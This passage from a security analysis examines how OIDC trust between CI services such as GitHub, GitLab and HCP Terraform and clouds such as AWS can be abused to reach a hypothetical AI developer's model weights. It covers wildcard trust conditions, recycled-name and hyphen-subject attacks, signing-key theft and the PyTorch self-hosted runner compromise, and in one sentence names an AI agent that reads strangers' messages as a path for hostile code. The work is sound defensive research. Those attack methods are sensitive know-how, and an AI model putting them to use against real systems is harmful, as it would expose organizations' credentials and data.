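Since June 2025, AWS has rejected new trust policies that lack the required test. The rule currently covers 17 shared issuers, including GitHub, GitLab, Terraform Cloud and the build service Buildkite, and specifies which claim the policy for each issuer must evaluate. It would have stopped the GDS error, because AWS checks the finished policy, not the Terraform file that produced it.

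For most issuers the required claim is the subject, but a rule about subjects alone would not be enough. Wiz, a security company, reviewed the public instructions of more than twenty vendors whose software obtains AWS credentials through OIDC, and found that some identify the customer in the audience and don't mention a subject. For Microsoft Defender, a security product, the essential check is on the session name, because the issuer address and audience contain long strings that look unique to each customer but are the same for all of them.

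AWS now requires the session-name test for that issuer. For vendors not on AWS's list, customers are responsible for finding the right condition in the vendor's documentation. One such vendor is env0, which automates infrastructure changes. Wiz found that env0 gives all its customers the same random-looking audience.

The rule still leaves old policies unchecked until someone edits them, and it allows tests that are too broad. The last three rows of the table all test the subject, and AWS's published requirement does not rule them out.

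### Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

In 2023, Rezonate found the equivalent of a missing subject condition on Google Cloud too. The attribute condition was optional, and some administrators had let every identity in a pool use a service account. If the pool accepted GitHub's tokens without a condition, any job on GitHub could use that account. The fix is to add a condition that admits only the customer's own organization and to grant access to one repository or subject instead of the whole pool.

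The organization-name error can probably occur on Google Cloud too. Rezonate said it does not, because Google does not support wildcards, but a Google attribute condition is an expression, and an administrator could write one that tests only the beginning of a name.

Microsoft Entra's standard credential prevents most of these errors because its trust depends on matching the subject, as Microsoft's *Migrate GitHub Actions federated credentials to immutable subjects* (2026) describes. An administrator can't omit the subject or use a wildcard in it, although an exact subject ending in `pull_request` is as broad in Entra as in AWS. Microsoft also offers, in preview, credentials that match claims against an expression. These accept wildcards, so they allow organization-wide and repository-wide trust.

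### How common are these errors now?

Nobody seems to have published a count of over-broad trust conditions for 2025 or 2026, though two recent studies measure related things. Wiz thinks AWS's measures have "mostly eradicated" missing subject tests for GitHub, but gives no figures.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) estimates from customer logs that 76% of organizations using GitHub Actions with AWS use federation for at least some jobs, and that 54% use it exclusively, up from 37% in 2024. There are therefore probably many more trust policies that could contain errors than in 2023, but Datadog did not examine what the policies allow. Skverer, of the security company Astrix, read customers' trust policies to find subjects whose owners had given up their names, but did not report how many policies contained wildcards. In a separate search of public GitHub code, he found that 814 of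 3,710 workflows using AWS roles (22%) displayed the role's identifier, so outsiders can still find roles to try.

Missing subject conditions are probably much rarer than they were, because AWS blocks new cases and old ones disappear as teams edit or retire their roles. Nothing similar has reduced the use of wildcards, which BoostSecurity still considered extremely common in 2026. An AI developer with a capable security team is therefore more likely to have an organization-wide or repository-wide pattern than a role open to all of GitHub, though this is a guess based on the habits of other cloud customers.

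Fennick can check for these errors by listing every role that trusts GitHub and working out which repositories, branches and people each condition admits. It should start with policies last edited before June 2025, because AWS has never checked them.

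## What follows from many customers sharing one token issuer?

A trust policy that names one exact repository can still admit a stranger who takes over the repository's name. Three shared issuers, GitHub, GitLab's hosted service and HCP Terraform (formerly Terraform Cloud), have built the token's subject from names that customers can give up. A cloud that checks only the subject can't distinguish a name's new owner from its old one. All customers of a shared issuer also depend on the same company to protect its signing keys. If an intruder stole the keys, even the narrowest trust policy would accept the intruder's tokens.

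### How a stranger inherits a trusted name

Suppose Fennick used to be called Vulpine and kept its code in a GitHub organization named `vulpine`. An engineer gave one role in the weights account a trust policy that accepted only `repo:vulpine/infrastructure:environment:production`. When the company changed its name, it moved its code to a new organization, deleted the old one and forgot about the role.

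GitHub lets other people register an abandoned name after a waiting period. Before GitHub changed its token subjects in 2026, a stranger could have taken `vulpine`, created a repository and an environment with the right names, and run a job there. GitHub would have signed a token whose subject matched the policy, and AWS would have issued credentials. AWS's rule that policies for shared issuers must test the subject would not have prevented this, because this policy does test it.

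Skverer named this attack Sub:jugation. The OpenID Connect specification should have prevented it by requiring that an issuer never reassign a subject, but GitHub's name-only subjects did not meet that requirement. GitHub now notes the requirement in its own reference.

Skverer took the AWS and Azure identities in Astrix's customer data that trusted GitHub and checked whether the GitHub owner named in each trust condition still existed. Anyone could register 14% of the owner names in AWS and 24% in Azure. Each deleted owner had, on average, more than 12 cloud identities that still trusted one of its repositories. Around 8% of identities were affected, regardless of their age.

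These are the only figures of their kind, and they have weaknesses. Astrix sells a product that finds neglected identities, its customers may not be typical, and nobody outside the company can check its data. Skverer does not report how many names he checked or how many of the roles he could have assumed. A free name doesn't prove that a project was abandoned, since a spelling mistake in a policy would look the same. Even if the true share were a third of what he found, a company with dozens of old roles would have good reason to check them. I expect AI developers that have merged, rebranded or reorganized their code to be among the more exposed, but no one has published data on them.

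An outsider also needs the role's identifier. Skverer spent six months collecting public workflows and found roughly 10,000 that used OIDC to reach one of the three large clouds. Over 13% showed the cloud identity in clear text. The rate was 29% for Google Cloud and 22% for AWS, but under 1% for Azure, where developers nearly always keep the identifier in a variable. Although Azure customers had the most stale trust in Astrix's sample, their public workflows were the least likely to expose the identifier.

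Owners in the public sample deleted about 60 names a month. Skverer multiplies this by the 13% to estimate that eight cloud identities a month become available to anyone who looks. The estimate assumes that owners who leave GitHub display identifiers as often as everyone else, and that the cloud roles still exist and trust the old name. It covers only public workflows. Fennick's infrastructure repository is private, so a stranger would struggle to find the forgotten role, but a former employee might remember the role and the old name.

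### GitHub's fix and its first flaw

Skverer reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. GitHub announced its fix, the numbered subject, on 23 April 2026. GitHub never reuses the numbers, so a new owner of an old name would get a different subject.

The first version joined each name to its number with a hyphen. GitHub allows hyphens in names, so a stranger could have registered an organization named `fennick-48213`. Organizations still produced name-only subjects unless they opted in to the new format, so the stranger's subject would have been identical to Fennick's new one.

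| Format | Start of Fennick's subject | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | `repo:fennick/infrastructure` | A later owner of the name `fennick` |
| Names and numbers with a hyphen (withdrawn) | `repo:fennick-48213/infrastructure-90577` | An organization actually named `fennick-48213`, with a repository named `infrastructure-90577` |
| Names and numbers with @ (current) | `repo:fennick@48213/infrastructure@90577` | Nobody, because GitHub does not allow @ in names |

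BoostSecurity noticed this within hours of the announcement. A stranger would have registered the matching name, then waited for Fennick to opt in and copy the new subject into its trust policies, as GitHub instructed customers to do on its settings page. If Fennick had used an organization-wide pattern, the stranger wouldn't have needed to match the repository's name.

The flaw in the hyphen format exposed more companies than the original problem, Sub:jugation, because it put every active organization at risk, not only names that their owners had given up. BoostSecurity demonstrated the flaw with two organizations of its own and reported it on 24 April. GitHub switched the feature off about an hour later, after roughly a day in operation. At least one other researcher had the same idea that day, and somebody registered an organization whose name combined AWS's name and number. BoostSecurity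 found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

GitHub then replaced the hyphen with @ and moved the start date for new, renamed and transferred repositories from 18 June to 15 July 2026. Other repositories still have to opt in. The format does not apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run themselves.

### Which old trust policies does the fix protect?

The start date protects many policies that nobody has updated. If a stranger registered `vulpine` today and created a new `infrastructure` repository, GitHub would put numbers in its subject, so it would not match Fennick's old policy. Skverer advises that inactive GitHub names need no further fix once the change is in place. That is mostly right, with at least two exceptions.

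If a stranger took an abandoned name and created the repository before 15 July, that repository keeps the name-only format. If someone had already done this to `vulpine`, the forgotten role would still be open. GitHub's notice doesn't make clear whether older repositories change format when the owner renames the account, so Fennick should not assume they do.

The fix also covers only the subject. GitHub's tokens have separate claims for the names of the repository and its owner, and those claims still contain names without numbers. A Google Cloud condition that tests the owner's name would therefore accept a new owner of that name, even from a repository with a numbered subject. A condition on the owner's number would not. (AWS customers can also test the repository's number as a separate condition.)

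Opting in is less urgent for Fennick's current repositories, because nobody else can use the name `fennick` while the company holds it. The numbered format mainly protects against a future change of name. Roles that trust an owner who no longer exists are urgent, but opting in does nothing for them. Fennick should delete those roles. If it cannot do so quickly, it could register the old name again to keep strangers out.

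The Python package index, PyPI, avoided the problem by design. Developers can publish packages to PyPI from GitHub jobs with OIDC tokens. According to BoostSecurity, PyPI ignores the token's subject and checks the owner's ID number, which GitHub has long included as a separate claim. Neither a recycled name nor the hyphen trick would have worked against this check. BoostSecurity gives much of the credit to William Woodruff, who recommended it during the design. Three other package registries, npm, RubyGems and crates.io, ask maintainers to type in names, and BoostSecurity could not tell whether they convert the names to ID numbers internally.

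PyPI's protection depends on what each issuer provides, though. In 2024 a PyPI contributor noted that PyPI checked GitLab publishers by the name of their namespace (GitLab's equivalent of an owner), partly because of limitations in GitLab.

### GitLab, HCP Terraform and Microsoft Entra

Skverer reported the problem to GitLab at the end of March 2026. A week later, the outside service that sorts GitLab's bug reports closed the report as purely theoretical. GitLab reopened it in May and released a first fix on 1 June.

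GitLab still uses names in its default subject but now refuses to issue a token if another project once used the same path (the project's full name), according to GitLab's *OpenID Connect (OIDC) Authentication Using ID Tokens*. This protects old trust policies without any action by customers. It can also block a legitimate project that reuses a path. That project has to switch to a subject that begins with its permanent project number, which any other project can also choose to do.

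HCP Terraform, a HashiCorp product, has made less progress on this problem. The subject claim in its tokens consists of the names of the organization, project and workspace, followed by the run phase. HashiCorp's *Workload identity* lists permanent IDs only as separate claims. Any user can create an organization, according to HashiCorp's *Organizations*. Skverer reported the problem to HashiCorp in May 2026. HashiCorp added a warning for customers who rename an organization and said that a permanent solution would follow. HashiCorp's *Changelog* lists no change to the subject claim up to 12 November.

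This matters for weight stores because HCP Terraform is used to change cloud infrastructure, so a role that trusts it often has powers like deployer's. A customer who renames an organization should remove the old name from every trust policy before giving up that name. Where the cloud can test the separate claims, it is safer to check the organization's ID as well.

Microsoft Entra receives these tokens. Microsoft told administrators in August 2026 that existing name-based credentials for GitHub would keep working as long as the repository kept its name and format. To migrate, an administrator creates a second credential with the numbered subject, opts the repository in, tests the job and deletes the first credential. An application can have at most 20 federated credentials, according to Microsoft's *Important considerations and restrictions for federated identity credentials*. An application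 with more than ten name-based credentials would therefore have to migrate in batches.

Microsoft has also tightened the rules for its preview credentials, which match claims against an expression. Since August, *Flexible federated identity credentials (preview)* (2026) has required expressions for GitHub to test the ID number of the repository or its owner as well as the subject. Earlier examples tested neither number and often used a wildcard, so administrators who copied them should check their credentials. Microsoft requires a similar test of the project's ID number for GitLab subjects that are based on names.

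However, a condition that uses a project number can still be broad. Microsoft's *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (2026) recommends a GitLab expression that fixes the project number but accepts any branch or tag. The expression keeps out someone who later takes over the project's name, but, like the repository-wide wildcard, it lets in anyone who can create a branch.

### What if the issuer itself fails?

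All of these protections assume that the issuer signs only true statements. If a thief took GitHub's private signing key, they could write a token for Fennick's infrastructure repository, with the right numbers, branch and environment, and sign it themselves. AWS would find the signature valid against GitHub's public key, and every corrected trust policy in the previous section would accept the token.

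The thief would not need to access Fennick's code or run a job, so Fennick's build records would contain no trace of the theft. The thief would have to know the role's identifier and the subject it expects, but a capable group could probably find both. The same key would also work against every other customer who trusts that issuer, on any cloud.

GitHub could end the attack by replacing the key if it knew about the theft. Until then, Fennick could only remove GitHub as a trusted issuer or block the affected roles, which would also stop its own deployments. Sessions the thief had already opened could last up to 12 hours unless Fennick revoked them.

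No CI provider seems to have reported the theft of its OIDC signing keys. The nearest precedent is from 2023, when Microsoft disclosed that a China-based group had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organizations, including US government agencies. Those tokens gave access to mailboxes, but someone with a CI provider's stolen key could forge tokens for build jobs in the same way.

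An intruder inside a CI provider might be able to get tokens signed without stealing the signing key. If they could alter customers' jobs or the records from which the provider fills in claims, the provider's own systems would sign the tokens for them. CircleCI's breach shows how someone might gain that access. In December 2022, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The intruder used it to reach production systems and copy customers' stored secrets. CircleCI had encrypted the secrets, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running process. On 4 January 2023, the company told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it.

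CircleCI did not report that anyone had forged OIDC tokens, and it advised customers to use OIDC so that they would have fewer long-lived secrets to lose. This was sensible because a stolen cloud key works until its owner replaces it, and thousands of customers had to do so separately. With federation, the provider can shut out an intruder centrally by removing their access and changing its signing key. That may come too late for a weight store, because the intruder needs to succeed only once, and CircleCI's intruder was active for about two weeks before the company told its customers.

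An issuer can also issue a misleading token without an intruder. GitLab lets developers propose a change from a fork, a separate copy of a project that may have a different owner. The GitLab bug report *CI ID Token Manipulated claims vulnerability for forked projects MR pipelines* describes a job for such a change whose token had the same subject as one for a job on the original project's main branch. A trust policy that admitted only the main branch would have accepted the token, because its signature was genuine and its subject matched.

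According to GitLab's *Connect to cloud services*, the subject for such a job currently contains the fork's path by default. Customers can choose to have the subject name the project that runs the job instead, but then a fork's `main` branch again looks like the original project's. GitLab suggests also requiring the `ref_protected` claim to be true, because it is always false for a change from another project.

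A provider's mistake can also go unreported for months. Between September 2025 and January 2026, GitHub accidentally sent out some customers' webhook secrets, which other services use to check that a message came from GitHub. GitHub disclosed this in April 2026, according to HashiCorp's *Remediation and Improved Secret Management for GitHub Webhook Secret Exposure* (2026). Those secrets cannot sign OIDC tokens, but a similar delay after the loss of a signing key would leave customers exposed without knowing it.

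### Would a separate issuer help?

A customer-specific issuer protects well against outsiders. If Fennick switched to its own GitHub issuer address and trusted no other, someone who registered `vulpine` would still get tokens from the standard address, but AWS would reject them whatever their subject. Fennick's address would end in its enterprise name, so it could never safely give up that name either. CircleCI's numbered addresses don't have this problem.

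The switch takes some work. GitHub changes the issuer in tokens across the whole enterprise, so every cloud account has to register the new address and every trust policy has to refer to it. Any policy an administrator misses will reject the jobs that rely on it. Fennick would still need to check the token's subject, since its toolkit jobs would use the same issuer as its infrastructure jobs.

A separate address gives much less protection against a stolen key. A thief could write Fennick's address into a forged token and sign it with the shared key unless the provider uses a different key for each customer, which GitHub does not promise in its reference. Even with separate keys, an intruder with broad access to the provider's systems might reach all of them. Customers should ask their provider about both risks before paying for a private issuer to protect against a compromise of the provider.

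Fennick could instead run the issuer itself, with GitLab Self-Managed, GitHub Enterprise Server or Terraform Enterprise. Fennick would then hold the signing key and decide who could register a name. A breach at a hosted CI provider would no longer give anyone a valid token for deployer. Running the issuer is also the most direct way to meet a strict reading of RAND's SL3, which forbids third-party services with access to the weights.

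Fennick would then have to protect the key. GitLab stores it encrypted in the server's database, so the weight store's security would depend partly on the people who manage that database and its backups. An attacker who wanted only Fennick's weights could concentrate on one server, which a small team might patch more slowly than GitHub or GitLab would.

Self-run issuers also lack some newer protections. AWS can test GitLab's permanent project number as a separate claim only for the hosted service. For a self-managed server, AWS can test only the subject, although Fennick could put the project number there. GitHub's numbered subjects aren't available on Enterprise Server, so one team inside Fennick could still inherit another team's old repository name.

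Changing the keys can also cause failures. HashiCorp's *Terraform Enterprise v202208-1 (647)* warns that runs that rely on workload identity fail after a certain number of key changes. HashiCorp fixed this in a July 2024 release, almost two years later. Until then, customers who changed their keys most often, which is normally good practice, would have hit the problem first.

For most companies, running their own issuer probably isn't worthwhile, because a hosted provider has more security staff and the shared key is not known to have been stolen. A developer that expects state-backed attackers has a stronger reason to run its own. It could limit the extra work by moving only the infrastructure repository to its own server and leaving the public toolkit on GitHub. The toolkit's publisher role would still trust the shared issuer, so an attacker with a forged token could still take the longer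 path of replacing a container image.

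## How narrowly can a cloud role be tied to one approved deployment?

Fennick still has to decide which of its own jobs may use the deployer role, whoever runs the issuer. Suppose it keeps the infrastructure repository on GitHub and gives the weights account a separate deployer role. That role should accept only the approved deployment, run from the main branch on a GitHub-hosted machine after a colleague has agreed to it.

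A trust policy can come close to tying a role to one approved deployment. Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation*, notes that AWS requires all the conditions in a policy to pass, so each new condition can only reduce the set of jobs that can assume the role. The table starts from an organization-wide pattern and adds conditions in order. The audience must equal `sts.amazonaws.com` at every step.

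| Condition added | Required value | Jobs it newly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`), as a pattern | `repo:fennick@48213/*` | Jobs from every other organization on GitHub |
| Repository number (`repository_id`) | `90577` | Jobs from the toolkit and Fennick's other repositories |
| Branch (`ref`) | `refs/heads/main` | Jobs from tags and other branches, and ordinary pull-request jobs |
| Deployment environment (`environment`) | `production` | Main-branch jobs that don't use the production environment |
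| Reusable workflow (`job_workflow_ref`) | `fennick/release/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@` and the full identifier of one commit | Production jobs that run another build definition, or another version of this one |
| Runner type, in an exact subject that replaces the pattern | `repo:fennick@48213/infrastructure@90577:environment:production:runner_environment:github-hosted` | Production jobs on machines that Fennick runs itself |

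The exact subject in the last row already includes the repository number and the environment, so Fennick could drop the separate conditions on those two values. Keeping them would protect the role if an engineer later replaced the exact subject with a pattern.

The policy must still include a subject condition because of AWS's rule for shared issuers. The sample GitHub policy in AWS's list of condition keys has none, so AWS would apparently reject it. Jones, in *AWS STS Finally Lets You Write Trust Policies That Actually Mean Something*, recommends keeping the subject broad and using the newer conditions to narrow access. For a weight store, an exact subject is better because it still limits access if someone removes one of the newer conditions.

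### The repository and the branch

In the earlier example of forty repositories, the repository condition alone cuts the number of people who can write a job for deployer from 150 to eight. A repository probably keeps its number when it moves to a new owner, so if Fennick sold a project and transferred its repository, the repository condition would still pass, but the owner's number in the subject would no longer match.

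The branch condition is useful only if Fennick has a GitHub rule requiring a second person to approve changes to `main`. AWS checks that the job ran from `main`, but it cannot check whether GitHub protects that branch. Without a review rule, any of the eight can put a change straight onto `main` and run it there.

### The deployment environment

When a GitHub job uses the production environment, its default subject contains the environment instead of the branch. Before AWS could test the branch separately, a customer who used the default subject could require a specific branch or a specific environment, but not both. Akaike says that many customers instead used a repository-wide wildcard, which required neither.

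AWS checks only the environment's name. The protection comes from rules that an administrator sets in GitHub, and a new environment may have none. GitHub creates an environment when a job refers to one that doesn't exist. If Fennick put `production` in its trust policy but forgot to set up the environment, anyone who could edit a build definition could satisfy the condition by adding that name to a job.

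Under the rules in GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, Fennick can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but one approval is enough, and reviewers can approve deployments they started unless Fennick forbids it. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so Fennick can choose people who cannot change the code they approve. Fennick would need GitHub's Enterprise plan to require reviewers for its private infrastructure repository, because the cheaper plans offer required reviewers only for public repositories.

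Another rule limits which branches may deploy to the environment. "Protected branches only" admits every branch if the repository has no branch protection rules, so naming `main` directly is safer. An asterisk matches a slash in an AWS condition but not in a GitHub branch pattern, so an engineer who copies a pattern from GitHub to AWS may admit more branches than intended.

A branch rule that admits only `main` excludes ordinary pull requests. Since the change described in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub checks the rule for these against the temporary merge of the proposed change, not the name of the contributor's branch. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs the default branch's build definition in response to a pull request, and GitHub then checks the rule against the default branch. The token's branch claim is presumably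 `main` as well, so such a job would pass both GitHub's branch rule and AWS's branch condition. AWS has no condition for the event that started a GitHub job, so Fennick has to rely on the reviewer or the workflow condition to stop it.

By default, administrators can bypass an environment's rules. Fennick can turn this off, but anyone who can edit the rules can turn it on again or remove the reviewers. An attack graph should therefore include a privilege edge to deployer from everyone who can edit the rules. If two of the eight people are administrators, those two can act alone even under good rules, while the other six need a colleague's help.

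### The reusable workflow

A reusable workflow lets one team define the deployment steps while another writes the infrastructure files. GitHub's *About reusable workflows* explains that most claims in the token describe the repository that calls the workflow, while `job_workflow_ref` identifies the called file and its version. Jones points out that an engineer cannot get around a condition on this claim by copying the approved steps into a new file, because the copy would have a different path and AWS would reject it. AWS can also check a workflow's name, but this check is much weaker because an engineer can give another file the same name.

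The policy should specify the workflow's version by commit. The sample policies from AWS and Jones accept whatever is on the workflow repository's main branch. At Fennick, anyone who could change that branch could change what deployer runs, even without access to AWS or the infrastructure repository. A tag has the same weakness if someone can move it. A commit's identifier is calculated from its contents, so it always refers to the same file. One of GitHub's examples uses a commit, but another ends in `@*`, which accepts every version, including those on unreviewed branches.

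The file may call other shared components by branch or tag, and those components can change while the file's identifier stays the same. Fennick should fix their versions too.

GitHub's tokens also have a `job_workflow_sha` claim, which GitHub (2023) added along with the repository number. It gives the workflow's commit even if the caller refers to the workflow by branch. AWS cannot check this claim, so the infrastructure repository must call the workflow by its commit for the strict policy to match.

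GitHub suggests combining the workflow condition with an organization-wide subject, which lets any repository in the organization use the approved deployment steps. This is sensible for ordinary applications but too loose for the deployer role, because the workflow applies the calling repository's infrastructure files, and those files could grant access to the weights. According to GitHub's token reference, a token generated in a reusable workflow is also accessible from the caller's context if both are in the same organization. The calling repository therefore needs as much protection as the workflow.

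### The runner

GitHub's `runner_environment` claim is either `github-hosted` or `self-hosted`. Fennick requires `github-hosted` because, as GitHub warns, jobs on self-hosted runners don't run in an isolated container even if they use an environment. A developer that preferred its own machines could require `self-hosted`, but any self-hosted runner available to the repository would pass, because the claim doesn't identify the machine.

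AWS cannot test this claim directly in a GitHub token, but Fennick can have GitHub add it to the subject through a template that lists the subject's claims. GitHub's examples add other claims but not this one, so Fennick should print the claims from a test job and check the exact string before relying on it. An engineer could not fake the extra field by putting it in an environment's name, because GitHub replaces any colon inside a value with `%3A`. A repository administrator could change the template, but the new subject would not match the one the role requires, and deployments would stop.

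In a worked example by catnekaise, the job instead starts by exchanging its token with Amazon Cognito, AWS's login service for applications, which copies the runner type and workflow reference into tags. AWS policies can test these tags after the role session begins, but can't test the original claims then. A policy on the weights bucket could therefore require the approved workflow as well. This adds another service whose settings can grant access to the role, so it is probably worthwhile only if Fennick needs the check at the bucket.

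### What can each cloud test?

Most of this policy relies on conditions that AWS announced on 2 February 2026. AWS added nine conditions for GitHub and one for each of three other issuers: the organization number for Google, the project ID for CircleCI, and the ID of the requesting resource for Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. A CircleCI customer can therefore use the new condition to distinguish between projects, but not between branches within a project.

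Jones complained at the time that AWS had no conditions for GitLab and could not test the GitHub owner's ID number. AWS has since added both, along with conditions for Buildkite. According to AWS's current authorization reference, customers of GitLab's hosted service can test whether the branch is protected, what started the pipeline and which type of runner it used, while GitHub's customers have no direct condition for any of these.

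The new conditions also work in resource control policies, which limit access to resources across an organization's AWS accounts. These policies cannot grant access, but they can block a role session that the role's own trust policy would allow. Fennick's security team could use one to reject every GitHub job that tries to enter the weights account unless it comes from repository 90577. If an engineer later loosened deployer's trust policy, jobs from other repositories would still be blocked. This works only if deployer cannot change the resource control policy, since deployer can rewrite the policies in its own account.

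Google Cloud can test more claims. Fennick could write an attribute condition that requires a specific runner type, triggering event and workflow commit, without changing the token's subject claim. The condition would apply to every job that uses the same provider, so Fennick would probably want a separate pool for the weights to avoid locking out jobs with other purposes.

With Entra's standard credential, Fennick would have to put everything it wanted to check into one customized subject claim. A template with the repository, environment and workflow reference would cover most of the strict policy. Microsoft's preview credentials can check some claims separately.

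### Custom properties

GitHub also offers a way to grant access by custom property, a label that an organization attaches to its repositories to record, for example, which team owns them or how sensitive their data is. According to GitHub's *Actions OIDC tokens now support repository custom properties* (2026), administrators of an organization or enterprise choose which properties go into tokens, and tokens from every repository with a value for a chosen property then include it automatically. The feature became generally available on 2 April 2026.

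Custom properties reduce upkeep because a cloud administrator can write one rule for all repositories with the value `production`, and a new repository gets access when someone gives it that value. GitHub says this works with AWS, but AWS's list of conditions doesn't include custom properties, so AWS customers have to add the property to the subject.

This convenience is a problem for a weight store, because anyone who can set the property can grant access without changing the trust policy in AWS. A reviewer would have to check GitHub as well as the policy to see which repositories it admits. Properties with several values need particular care, because GitHub joins the values into one string and suggests testing whether it contains the right one. A search for `prod` would also match `nonprod`. Fennick could reasonably use properties for roles that download shared packages, but the trust policy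 for the deployer role should name the repository.

### What does the strict policy cost?

Each condition is another value that can go out of date. Only the repository number stays valid through every change in this table.

| Change at Fennick | Conditions that stop matching |
|---|---|
| The infrastructure repository gets a new name | Subject |
| The GitHub organization gets a new name | Subject and workflow reference |
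| Someone moves or renames the workflow file | Workflow reference |
| The team approves a new version of the workflow | Workflow reference |
| The main branch gets a new name | Branch |
| The production environment gets a new name | Subject and environment |

Most of the maintenance will come from new workflow versions. Suppose Fennick has a separate deployer in each of its three accounts and approves a new version every two weeks. To avoid an interruption, it adds the new commit to each policy before removing the old one, which makes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 policy edits a year. Fennick could reduce this by accepting a tag and forbidding anyone to move it, but the condition would then be only as strong as GitHub's rule for that tag. It could also require a specific commit only in the weights account, where a mistake would do the most harm, and accept a protected tag in the other two.

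Mistakes in editing these conditions usually lock out a legitimate job, so Jones recommends trying new conditions in a non-production account first. Because a lockout can delay an urgent repair, Fennick needs a way to make such repairs without permanently keeping a second, looser role.

Under this policy, protecting the weights also depends heavily on GitHub administrators, who control the branch rules and the environment's reviewers even though they may not have AWS accounts. Fennick should keep this group small and review changes to its membership as carefully as changes to the key policy. An administrator who turned off every rule in the infrastructure repository would still have to use the approved workflow, because AWS checks the workflow's commit. But that workflow applies whatever infrastructure files are on `main`, where the administrator could then put anything.

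The claims identify an approved job's origin but cannot show whether its code is malicious, and they stay the same if the job downloads and runs something harmful. GitHub (2026) acknowledged a version of this problem in June, when it began blocking `pull_request_target` jobs from fetching a fork's proposed code by default. The block does not cover code from other untrusted repositories, and customers can opt out of it.

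## What can an attacker reach from inside a build job the cloud trusts?

If hostile code runs in a Fennick job that meets every condition in the deployer role's trust policy, it can use the job's AWS credentials as easily as Fennick's own code can. Hostile code can get into such a job through a build machine that outsiders also use, a third-party build step, or an AI agent that reads messages from strangers. What the attacker gains depends on what the job and its machine hold.

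| What hostile code can take | What it gives access to | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| The job's own GitHub token | The repository, within the job's permissions | Until the job ends |
| Stored secrets that the job uses | Whatever each secret opens | Until someone replaces the secret |
| The ability to request OIDC tokens | Every role whose trust policy admits the job | Until the job ends, though the cloud sessions can last longer |
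| Credentials from a sign-in step | The role that the job signed in to | Usually an hour, at most 12 |
| The machine's own cloud role | Whatever the machine may do | As long as the intruder stays on the machine |
| The machine's network connections | Internal services that accept requests from that network | As long as the intruder stays on the machine |

A job that can request OIDC tokens can assume any role that accepts its token, not just the role it normally uses. If the deployer roles in Fennick's three accounts all accept the same subject, hostile code in a routine deployment to the build account can also assume the deployer role in the weights account. Fennick could prevent this by giving each account its own deployment environment and naming that environment in the deployer role's trust policy.

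### Build machines that outsiders can use

Machine-learning projects often attach self-hosted runners to their repositories because their jobs need more computing power than GitHub's machines offer, according to Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack* (2024).

By default, any workflow in a repository can use a machine attached to it. In a public repository, this includes a workflow that a stranger proposes in a pull request from a fork. The main safeguard is an approval rule. Under GitHub's current default, a maintainer has to approve jobs for first-time contributors, but anyone who has had a change merged can run jobs without approval. GitHub warns that a corrected typo is enough to qualify. The default was the same in 2023, when two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, used a typo to get into the build system of PyTorch, a widely used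 machine-learning library. (Wiz (2024) dates the public account to 11 January 2024.)

After PyTorch merged their correction, Khan and Stawinski opened a draft pull request whose job gave them lasting control of three self-hosted machines. That job had little other access, but PyTorch reused its machines between jobs. The researchers waited for one of the project's own jobs to run and took its GitHub token, which could write to the repository.

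They used that token to change a script on a new branch and start a weekly job that ran the script. The job ran on GitHub's machines, not PyTorch's, and used two more powerful GitHub tokens. The researchers took both, which gave them access to more than 93 repositories, many of them private. With a similar attack they took AWS keys and confirmed that the keys could write to the storage holding PyTorch releases. They put Stawinski's name in the title of a release as proof, but did not replace any software.

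The researchers also thought they could have added code to PyTorch's protected main branch by using one stolen token to propose a change and another, from a different automated account, to approve it. They did not try this. If it had worked, the change would have met a two-person rule without involving two people, so Fennick should not count an automated account as a reviewer. By default, GitHub prevents jobs in new organizations from approving pull requests with their own tokens, but that setting does not cover tokens belonging to separate bot accounts.

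Federation would have stopped part of the attack. PyTorch kept its AWS keys as stored secrets, which the researchers could reach through a job on their own branch. If PyTorch had used a federated role that accepted only the main branch, AWS would have rejected that job. But an intruder on a reused machine can wait for a main-branch job that is allowed to request OIDC tokens and request one from inside it. This is the main reason a reused machine is worse than a disposable one. GitHub withholds secrets from a stranger's pull-request job, and should normally withhold permission to request an OIDC token too, but those limits no longer help once the stranger can interfere with other people's jobs.

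TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, had a similar weakness. In Praetorian's account, Khan and Stawinski chose not to attack it because they might have disrupted Google's systems. They found from public build logs and settings that past contributors could run jobs without approval, that several workflows shared the same machine, and that at least one of those workflows had a token with broad write access. Another workflow used a secret for publishing TensorFlow packages. The researchers concluded that an attacker could publish malicious releases, and Google accepted the report as a critical supply-chain flaw. The evidence is weaker than for PyTorch because nobody ran the attack, but the method would have been nearly the same.

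Google responded by requiring approval for every pull request from a fork and giving jobs on self-hosted machines read-only GitHub tokens. PyTorch kept the looser approval rule and added other controls. Meta, which handled the PyTorch report, considered the problem mitigated by October 2023, but the researchers told Meta that it wasn't fully fixed. PyTorch had been warned earlier that year, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on one of its build machines.

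Neither case involved a weight store, and neither account shows access to a machine's own cloud role. Praetorian says it did not confirm what TensorFlow's machine could reach over the network. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns that self-hosted runners usually have access to internal networks and may keep credentials from earlier jobs.

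The machine's cloud role could matter more than anything in the job. On AWS, a program on a machine with a role can ordinarily get that role's credentials from a local address. The program needs no GitHub token, so deployer's trust policy does not affect this route. A stranger's job can take the credentials immediately, without waiting for another job, so a disposable machine gives no protection if it starts with a powerful role.

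Suppose Fennick tests its public toolkit on spare machines in the training account, and those machines can assume archiver. Someone whose only earlier contribution to the toolkit was a typo fix could open a pull request, run code on a training machine and read the weights through archiver. Whether any AI developer has such a setup is unknown, but it would be tempting because testing a machine-learning library properly requires the same scarce chips as training.

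Moving jobs to GitHub's machines removes most of these risks, but a build system also produces the images those machines run. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes a critical misconfiguration that gave Khan access to internal GitHub infrastructure, a finding for which GitHub paid him $20,000. Khan thought an attacker could very likely have used it to add malicious code to the base images for all of GitHub's hosted runners. A trust policy that required a GitHub-hosted runner would have accepted jobs from runners using the altered images.

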